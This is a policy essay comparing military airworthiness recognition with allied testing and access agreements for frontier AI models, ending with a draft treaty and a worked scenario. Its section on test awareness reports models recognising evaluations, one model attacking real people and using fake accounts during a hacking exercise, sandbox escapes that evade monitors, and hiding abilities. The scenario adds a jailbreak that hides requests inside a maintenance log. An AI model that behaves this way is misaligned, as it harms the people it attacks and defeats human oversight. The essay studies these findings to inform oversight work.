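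Aerospace's *Harmonising Military Airworthiness* (2015) explains that the forum adapted EASA's civil rules and kept their terminology, aiming to make the EMARs "as military as necessary but as civil as practicable". Aircraft makers already worked to the civil rules, and no air force had to adopt another country's military rules. In EDA's *EMAR 21* (2025), which covers aircraft certification, the letter M marks each requirement without a civil equivalent, so a company can see what the military adds.

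The EMARs bind a state only once it writes them into its own regulations. Defence Online reported that states had implemented them differently, which defeats part of their purpose. The joint body only coordinates, because the governments gave it no power over national authorities. According to Aerospace, such power would have been inappropriate for reasons of sovereignty. Even so, the Dutch defence minister said "We all speak EMAR" at a conference organised by EDA (2025).

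### How one authority recognises another

Two authorities can have the same rules but apply them with different care, so EDA's recognition guide, *EMAD R* (2025), warns that an authority that takes another's work at face value risks accepting a product below its own standards. The guide recommends a process for examining and comparing authorities' work, which the German military authority, for example, could use before accepting French certificates for a transport aircraft.

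1. The two authorities agree in writing what Germany wants to recognise, what legal constraints apply and how many staff each will provide.
2. The French authority answers a standard set of questions, with detailed evidence for each safety goal. The questions cover the authority itself, its inspections of aircraft in service, its oversight of factories and its certification work. Germany can leave out any part it doesn't need, except the part on the authority itself.
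3. German officials study the answers and then visit France to check them. If several countries visit together, each team still records its own conclusions.
4. The German team lists the goals that France does not meet and decides which shortcomings it can tolerate and which need a remedy.
5. Germany issues a certificate of recognition. Both authorities sign arrangements that name the aircraft and the documents Germany will accept.

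France must then tell Germany about any significant change, such as new airworthiness rules or a serious loss of qualified staff. The two countries should review the arrangement regularly, preferably every four years.

The German officials check whether the French authority is competent to run and judge safety tests. They never repeat the French tests, which would take much longer. The check takes three or four days, whereas assessing the technical codes behind the certificates would take months. Because the officials don't assess the codes, they can miss a weakness in them.

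Recognition also leaves each state responsible for its own aircraft. If Germany relies on a French certificate, the French authority takes on no liability, and Germany can suspend or withdraw its recognition. For these reasons, recognition needs common or at least comparable requirements, an audit of the other authority and access to its evidence.

Accepting each other's safety tests can save allies a good deal of work. *A common language for military airworthiness*, by Baines Simmons, an aviation safety consultancy with an interest in the subject, describes a recent case. When F-16 fighters went to Ukraine and Romania in 2025, three national authorities used shared airworthiness standards to coordinate the certification paperwork.

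### The A400M

The A400M transport aircraft shows how far partners can share the work of certifying one design. Airbus first sought civil certification. According to EASA's *The Agency grants initial type certificate to Airbus Military for the A400M*, the agency certified the engine in 2011 and the propellers in March 2012 before giving the aircraft a restricted certificate. A full civil certificate followed in March 2013. EASA described the civil configuration as the baseline from which national military authorities would certify the aircraft to their own requirements.

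The military part went to a committee with one representative from each of the seven launch nations: Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain, Turkey and the UK. The European Air Transport Command's *A400M recommended for military certification* reports that a chief engineer from the French procurement agency, the DGA, chaired the committee. Fifteen working groups covered subjects such as avionics and electronic warfare.

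The last stages of approving the A400M took less than two weeks in July 2013. According to AviationNews.eu's *Airbus Military A400M achieves first military standard acceptance*, the nations' common basis for military certification was approved on 19 July, on the committee's recommendation. The DGA issued a French military type certificate on 24 July, as EATC's *A400M overcomes last hurdles* records. Days later OCCAR, the European organisation that manages joint arms programmes, accepted the aircraft for all seven nations. These steps were quick only because the evidence already existed, after ten years of development and more than 5,000 hours of test flights.

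Besides recognising each other's work, the A400M partners sat on the same committee and saw the same evidence. Despite sharing a certificate, they made separate decisions about the risk after an A400M crashed near Seville in May 2015, killing four people. The aircraft was on a test flight before delivery, and engine data had been lost when software was installed. Britain, Germany and Turkey grounded their aircraft, while France continued the most urgent flights.

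### What the EU, the US and the UK require of a frontier model

Allies have no common requirements for frontier AI from which recognition could begin.

| | EU | United States | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, with independent evaluators under the Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office can run its own tests | The developer. Federal agencies test if the developer agrees | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees |
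| Before or after release | The developer tests before release and afterwards. The AI Office can test once the model is on the market | Agencies may have access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do | Both |
| Binding | Yes, although the Code itself is voluntary | Not at federal level. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
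| Sanction | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model | None for refusing a test. Up to $1 million per violation in California | None |

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three with binding rules on testing. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

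These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, to have independent evaluators assess it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and find another way to show that they do.

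The Act has two exclusions that matter to allies. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A version of a model built only for a defence ministry would be exempt, but the company's public model would still be covered. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer must finish its safety tests by the day of release, but it is much less clear what the EU can do about a dangerous model that the developer does not release.

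In the United States, President Trump's order of June 2026 made early government access to AI models voluntary. Much of the testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, cannot compel a developer to submit a model or stop a release. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which showed in June 2026 that it could shut off a model through export controls. An American developer may therefore find it prudent to accept a test that no law requires.

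The UK has no general AI law and no comparable export power over American models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading systems before and after release and helps developers strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI relies on agreements with developers and on public pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

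Such arrangements last only as long as the developer finds them useful. In September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the British institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The institute could do nothing about it. By early December it had tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, but an ally that relied on British results would have had none for Mythos 5.1.

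### What the institutes have tested together

The institutes began working together in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The UK coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The network works mostly on how to measure things, as its new name suggests, and does not certify models.

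Its members have run three joint tests.

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method, and in how a team had optimised the model to run, could change the results, so two institutes could report different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

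*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes a February 2025 test, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The teams gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. Human reviewers and the AI model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe, so an institute that relied only on automatic grading could reach a different verdict from one that used human reviewers. The teams concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture and clearer instructions for reviewers.

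The third test, in July 2025, concerned AI agents, which plan a task and use tools to carry it out. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the problem areas. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The teams used public benchmarks and focused on problems of method, because agent testing was still new. UK AISI said the aim was to build common best practices.

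The airworthiness forum was at roughly this stage when it started writing common rules. The teams learned why their results differed, which they would need to know before relying on each other. But they worked with public test questions, and at least the first two tests used models that anyone could download. The institutes do not seem to have gone on to audit one another or to test an unreleased frontier model together.

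The American position is also uncertain. The United States is not among the nine members listed as participants in the second and third tests, though it is home to most of the companies whose models the others want tested. But CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, where they discussed automated evaluations. NIST (2026) noted that the consensus at the meeting reflected much of CAISI's work and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network. That is normal for a government agency, but it means the others should expect to negotiate over the methods as well as discuss them.

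Smaller agreements may go further. According to UK AISI, in 2026 it and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research findings, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on safe development.

### One model, three regimes

Suppose an American company finishes a model called Heron in March and plans to release it worldwide on 1 June. The company has signed the Code of Practice and wants good relations with all three governments.

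The company notifies the Commission that Heron has passed the computing threshold. It runs its own tests in March and gives CAISI access in April. In May the British institute and an independent evaluator, hired by the company to satisfy the Code, each run their own tests. When the company releases Heron, it sends the AI Office its report. In July the AI Office has doubts and decides to test Heron itself.

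| Step | Would a shared result save work? | May the authority rely on it instead of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own tests | Yes, if all three accepted one set of documents | The EU leaves the duty with the company, even if someone else runs the tests |
| CAISI's tests | Yes, especially on hacking and biology | Yes, since no federal law requires CAISI to test |
| British institute's tests | Yes, on the same subjects | Yes, since no British law sets a test |
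| Independent evaluation under the Code | Yes, if the evaluator could reuse a government's results | Probably in part, if the evaluator is qualified and independent |
| AI Office's evaluation | Yes, as evidence | No. It can read a foreign result but cannot hand over its decision |

Accepting each other's tests could save considerable time. Suppose CAISI, the British institute and the independent evaluator each need 15 working days, ten of them for hacking and biology tests that all three run in much the same way. Together they spend 45 days. If one of them ran the common tests and the other two each spent two days checking the records, the total would be 29 days (10 for the common tests, 15 for the separate ones and 4 for checking). The company would also set up the common tests only once, and it might release Heron sooner or give the testers more time for the questions on which they differ.

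EU law is the main legal obstacle, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Article 39 of the AI Act lets testing bodies in a non-EU country assess high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, if the EU has an agreement with that country. The Act has no such clause for general-purpose models, so the EU would need new legislation to accept a British or American certificate for Heron. The Commission could still use a foreign test result as evidence under current law.

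Confidentiality can make it hard to share test results. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an arrangement that protects it, but this may exclude testing institutes that are not regulators. American agencies may also have classified their results, or may treat details of a dangerous capability as controlled technology. If the company makes a separate Heron for the French army, the AI Act will not cover that version, and France will review it under its own military rules.

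Allies can keep pace with new models more easily by recognising each other's testing institutes than by recognising individual results. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. If allies had to negotiate over each certificate, the next model would be out before they finished. In the airworthiness system, by contrast, an authority is audited once, and its partners can then accept a series of documents for the aircraft they have agreed on.

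### Who sees the evidence

The French airworthiness authority can show its German counterpart how it reached a decision. But much of the safety evidence for a frontier model belongs to its developer, and an outside tester may not be allowed to share it.

The American nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR disclosed in its summary (METR, 2026) that it was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed it off. METR had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, so its assessment rested mainly on what Anthropic had supplied.

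In October METR had much deeper access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, out of concern that it could help other developers catch up. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

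An allied government reading these papers can see METR's verdict but cannot check most of the reasons for it. Relying on that verdict is close to accepting another authority's work at face value, which the airworthiness guide warns against. Government institutes might do better, because their staff have security clearances and can sign confidentiality agreements. But Anthropic's reason for redacting would still apply. For example, a French official with access to an American company's training methods works for a government that would like Mistral, a French developer, to catch up.

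METR's disclosures still help because they list what Anthropic withheld, so readers can tell which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. Allies could require at least the same disclosure from any institute whose results they accept.

### A model can notice the test

Unlike an aircraft wing, a frontier model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A good result would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness".

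In December 2026 UK AISI published new evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once told that a monitor was watching.

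A model's output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites earlier British tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of its interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and mentioned this in 11 per cent of its interactions.

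METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows the effects of this problem. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. They found the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

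In the best-known case of machines that respond to tests, Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched on the full exhaust cleaning only during them. Under the EU's mutual recognition rules, one member state's approval of a car was valid in all the others, so a false result in one country spread to the rest. The cheating came to light after researchers in the United States measured the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, and investigators could find it, but a frontier model can notice tests without anyone programming it to.

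### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a model can notice a test without behaving better in it. Mythos 5 may even have behaved worse. In July 2026 the British institute gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

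The institute later replayed the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

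I find this convincing as far as it goes, but it helps with only half of the results.

If Heron attacks a stranger's computer during a British test, the other allies have good reason to worry, even if it believed it was being tested. Perfect behaviour is weaker evidence of safety, because Heron may have recognised the test. Allies could therefore agree to act on each other's bad results without having to treat good results as reassurance.

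A similar distinction applies between tests of what a model can do and tests of what it tends to do. If Heron breaks into a test network, it has that ability, whether or not it noticed the test. A model might still deliberately do badly to hide an ability, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Heron's three evaluators duplicate hacking and biology tests the most, so these are the natural place to begin recognizing each other's results.

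Testers can also look inside the model for awareness of being tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, and could tell test prompts from prompts in real use. Anthropic now does something comparable with its own models. Its investigators read a model's internal states, and another model judges whether awareness of a test affected a choice. By this measure, awareness affected a choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An institute would need that estimate to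 correct its results, and access to the model's internals to check it.

Allies could also rely less on tests and monitor the model in use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. The British findings make this look harder than it did a year ago. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only the model's actions, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute still considers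 monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

Developers can also try to train models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, and Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published constitution. However, it is hard to tell whether the training worked. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the replayed hacking exercise, but Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum. They disagree even though Anthropic has full access to the models.

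Airworthiness authorities rarely have to judge each other's tests without an agreed standard, because they settled long ago what a safe aircraft must withstand. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about auditing and verifying AI developers before the science can support it, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. One institute could therefore audit another's staff and procedures and still not know whether the other's verdict on that risk was right.

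## Writing an allied agreement on frontier AI, clause by clause

Since the June cut-off, company heads and several governments have proposed international bodies for frontier AI. Most of the proposals are about who should set standards and test models. Arms agreements are more useful on the narrower question of what one ally may do when it wants to stop the others' access.

### An American-led coalition

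On 17 June, five days after the US order against Anthropic, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI joined the G7 leaders for a closed lunch at Evian. According to accounts relayed in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that countries cooperate on trade in chips and on "structured access" to frontier models, meaning access on set conditions, and that they exclude China. The company heads wanted the United States to lead, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that it could take a leading role in setting standards.

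Each company head also published a plan, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares the plans to existing regulators.

- Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from the first day, like the Federal Aviation Administration.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that the industry funds and the US government oversees. His model is FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Developers would hand over new models 30 days before launch, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).
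- Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum under American leadership, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his promise to make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

Constantin (2026) points out in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want outsiders to test models before release and a single body to be able to restrict access to dangerous ones. American officials would make the final decisions under Amodei's plan and oversee the body that made them under Hassabis's. Altman's forum would include government representatives, but his promise does not specify who would judge whether a country had followed the rules. PYMNTS doubted that a coalition under American leadership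 could overcome European and Canadian fears of an American "kill switch".

Washington has since chosen a milder arrangement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six developers concluded in September. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may now let the industry set up its own regulatory body. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) had already reported that the three companies were developing Hassabis's idea. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define their own oversight. Allies can also object that an American industry body under an American intelligence chief would have little reason to consult Berlin or Tokyo before acting.

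### Canada, Britain and the EU

Carney compared the June shutdown to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. By September he was proposing a "technology stability" board to other leaders. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot bind them. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, has not said in his reported remarks who would sit on the new board or how it would make decisions. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). On 3 December he said something had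 to be set up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

Carney was also among the leaders and ministers from 21 countries who, with the European Commission, called on 22 September for mandatory testing before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore signed. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not. The signatories could therefore write standards together, but they have no authority over the companies whose models worry them most.

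The British plan would include those missing powers, since both the United States and China belong to the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it would cover human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent evaluation, and steering AI towards beneficial uses. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could water down the text. The date is also late, and Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. He wants international principles first, but his critics at home include Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which asked in September for comprehensive AI legislation.

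Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels hopes a global pact is more likely now that Trump is weakened, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw Congress as a possible but slow partner for talks. Congress can pass laws on access to models, but the president negotiates with other states and can veto bills. The Commission is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN at once, so it is unclear who would make decisions under it. Uuk also describes an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the EU to enforce its AI Act fully, build the capacity to check what developers declare, and back the Canadian board.

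### Models built together and models built by one ally

Allies could fund a model together, as they do aircraft. Canada's funding for Bengio's work, for example, could grow into a joint programme if other governments contributed in return for a say. Suppose Canada, Germany and Britain pay for a model called Lantern, which finds weaknesses in the control software of power grids. Canada hosts it, Germany supplies much of the training data and Britain pays the largest share. Each country can withhold its contribution, so each can ask for a veto and then give up part of it in return for other terms.

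Germany has no such bargaining position with Claude or GPT. A treaty between governments couldn't oblige Anthropic to serve anybody. It could only bar Washington from stopping Anthropic. That is a much smaller promise, but the allies would have welcomed it in June. Washington might make it in exchange for European help in keeping chipmaking technology from China.

An agreement should therefore have two sets of terms. Here is one possible draft, with the arms rule behind each clause.

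| Clause | If allies fund the model together | If one ally's company built it | Arms rule behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every model that two or more parties fund | Models that show a listed dangerous capability in an agreed test | The 2021 agreement's list of sensitive goods |
| Notice | A funder warns the others 10 days before it restricts users or promises the model to an outside government | The supplier state warns allied governments 10 days before it cuts off their users | Notice before formal sales negotiations |
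| Grounds | A danger that another funder's testers can check, or national security | The same | Direct interests or national security |
| Time limits | Funders object to new access within 10 days of notice or new evidence. A lone objection ends after 30 days | The supplier state may renew a restriction every 30 days, with reasons each time | Two months to object |
| Shared tests | Funders act on each other's bad results | Allied institutes that pass an audit see the evidence | Recognition between airworthiness authorities |
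| Limits on use | A short common list of banned uses, then each state's own law | The same, plus the developer's terms | The European Defence Fund's bar on some autonomous weapons |
| Third countries | An outside government gets hosted access unless a funder objects, and a copy of the weights only if all agree | The supplier state decides, and allies may not pass on their access | Re-export consent |
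| Emergencies | Any funder can have the model paused for 72 hours. A longer restriction needs a second funder | The supplier state can act at once, but keeps listed cyber defenders connected and holds talks within a day | Grounding aircraft after a crash |
| Exit | Six months' notice. A departing state keeps its copy but may not pass it on | Six months' notice, during which existing users keep access | Six months' notice |

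### What should bring a model under the rules

The 20 per cent rule works, more or less, for vehicles because the manufacturer can add up the invoices for the parts, but a trained model has no such parts. Suppose Germany paid 15 per cent of Lantern's cost and contributed a collection of unpublished software flaws for training. Germany would fall below the threshold by value, although its data did most to make Lantern dangerous. Nobody could remove the German contribution afterwards, because its influence is spread across all the weights.

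The percentage also fails for products built on a hosted model. A bank's fraud software might send each suspicious payment to an American model for a fraction of a cent. That model could account for less than 1 per cent of the product's value, but the product would stop working without it.

The EU's AI Act uses computing power as a trigger, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training. Developers know this figure before they have a finished model to test, so it can give early warning. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in a draft treaty that would cap the scale of training under a coalition led by the United States and China. But a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, passes 10²⁵ in under 12 days. As chips improve, the threshold covers more and more ordinary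 models, while a small model trained on a larger one's answers may stay below it.

**Capability results** directly measure what governments worry about, which is what a model can do. The standards body Demis Hassabis has called for would write benchmarks for sensitive areas such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Companies already classify their own models by capability. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave its Astra model the company's "critical" cyber rating before release. But results come late and depend on the test method, and a model may hide an ability.

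The clause on **who holds the weights** determines what anyone can do about a dangerous model, though it doesn't indicate how dangerous the model is. If a single host holds the weights, it can shut the model down. If three governments have copies, all three must cooperate to shut it down, and once the weights are published, nobody can recall them.

These triggers suit different clauses. Governments can use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide whether the agreement covers a company's model. The rules on third countries should depend on whether an outsider gets an account to use the model or a copy of it. A joint model needs no trigger, since its funders know they are funding it.

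The scope clause also depends on a list of dangerous capabilities. Arms officials can leave howitzers on a list for decades, but testers would have to revise an AI list every few months, and a government could resist an entry that covered a domestic company's next product.

### Notice, grounds and time limits

Under the 2021 agreement, a seller gives early notice of a sale. For AI, it is more urgent that a state that wants to stop access to a model notify the states whose users depend on it. Ten days' notice would let a hospital or bank move to another model.

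The case against advance notice is quite strong. The warning may reveal an unrepaired flaw to more people, and someone who knows that access will end has a reason to collect as many of the model's answers as possible before it does. Governments could limit these risks by telling only each other's testing institutes at first, but then the hospital would find out late.

The arms rule on grounds for objecting is the least suitable to copy unchanged, since nobody has defined "direct interests". The draft instead requires the objector to identify a danger that another party's testers can check, and to hand over the prompt that defeated the safeguards and a record of the model's answers. Anthropic says that in June it at first received only verbal evidence.

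Some evidence is secret, though. An intelligence service that learns from an intercepted message that a foreign army is using stolen accounts will not send that message to a foreign laboratory. No state with serious intelligence services would sign without a national security ground, but a government can use that ground to justify almost anything. The draft's only small gain is that a minister who relies on national security admits that nobody else can check the claim.

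Two months is too long for a hosted model, so the draft uses 30 days, the same figure as in the American voluntary review and Hassabis's plan. Unlike the 2021 agreement, the draft makes an objection expire if no other partner supports it. Under that rule, Germany would have needed another partner's support to delay the Typhoon sale for five years.

Letting an objection expire can also be dangerous. If testing takes 40 days and the objection ends after 30, new users get the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. The supplier state could also avoid the clause by acting before release, when there are no existing users to protect. Fortune (2026) reported, for example, that OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the general public until 9 July, and released it after saying the US government had given it a green light. No ally lost existing access, so none could have complained under such a clause.

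### Tests and limits on use

The draft borrows the auditing of testing institutes from airworthiness practice, but it does not have countries accept a partner's pass as their own. Funders would act at once on a bad result from any audited institute. This depends heavily on the institutes' honesty, since a government that disliked a sale could tell its testers to look hard for a fault, and they would probably find one in a frontier model.

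For limits on use, allies could copy the European Defence Fund, which bars one narrow class of weapon for everybody and leaves other uses to national law. A shared list for Lantern might ban attacks on civilian power grids and little else. But a state with its own copy of the weights can retrain the model to drop its safeguards, and its partners may never find out. Partners can check compliance only while the model stays with a host they trust. If the model belongs to a company, the clause could also conflict with the American memorandum on national security AI, under which no supplier may prevent a use the agencies depend on. Washington is unlikely to accept from allies a limit that it refuses from its own companies.

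### Third countries, emergencies and exit

Re-export consent suits copies of the weights, which are like delivered aircraft except that the new owner can duplicate them. It suits ordinary accounts poorly because companies sell hosted access to millions of foreigners, and requiring consent for each of them would in effect reinstate the June order. The draft therefore covers only promises to governments, though a government could get around the rule by having one of its companies open the account.

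After the A400M crash near Seville, each state decided for itself whether to keep flying. A state can likewise suspend its own users' access to a hosted model. But a flaw in the model's safeguards lets attackers anywhere harm people everywhere, so a state that objects will want the model turned off for everyone. The 72-hour pause allows this once for each flaw. Listed defenders keep their access during the pause, on the assumption that officials have vetted them.

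Seventy-two hours may be too short, since Anthropic needed more than two weeks in June to get Fable 5 back. Allies could shorten the delay by preparing for it. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the IDAIS series of meetings between scientists, recommends that safety authorities agree on contingency plans. For a hosted model, such a plan might keep the previous version ready to run.

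The statement also suggests making market access depend on compliance with global standards, a penalty that the arms agreements lack. This would be useful against a developer that refused testing, but not against a supplier state that broke its promise of access, because an ally that banned the model in response would only prolong its own loss of access.

The six months' notice for leaving is far too short for an aircraft in production but fairly generous for AI. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months, so existing users would keep access for about as long as the model stayed current. The hard part is that a departing state takes a copy of the joint model with it. Its former partners can forbid it to pass the weights on, but they could not check whether it had.

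### Lantern, day by day

In January 2027, Britain promises Chile's grid operators hosted access to Lantern from 15 March and a copy of the weights in the summer. It notifies Canada and Germany of the hosted access but not the copy, and neither objects.

On Monday 1 March, German testers find that Lantern will write working attack code for electricity substations if the request is hidden in a long maintenance log. That evening they send the log to the British and Canadian institutes, and Germany asks for a pause. Canada switches Lantern off at 6 p.m. for everyone except the listed defenders.

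The three governments talk on Tuesday. Britain complains that regional power companies missing from the list have lost a tool they use every day. Germany also objects to Chile's access, which it is allowed to do because the evidence is new.

By Wednesday both institutes have rerun the attack. It succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts in Canada and 5 of 20 in Britain, and the teams trace the difference to how much of the log each one used. Nobody disputes that the flaw exists. In the arms cases, governments could argue for months about a buyer's intentions without a shared fact like this one. This result justifies including the evidence rule and the shared tests in the agreement.

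The pause runs out at 6 p.m. on Thursday 4 March unless a second funder supports it. Canada supports it, so Lantern stays off. If Canada had not, the model would have been switched back on with a flaw that three institutes had confirmed.

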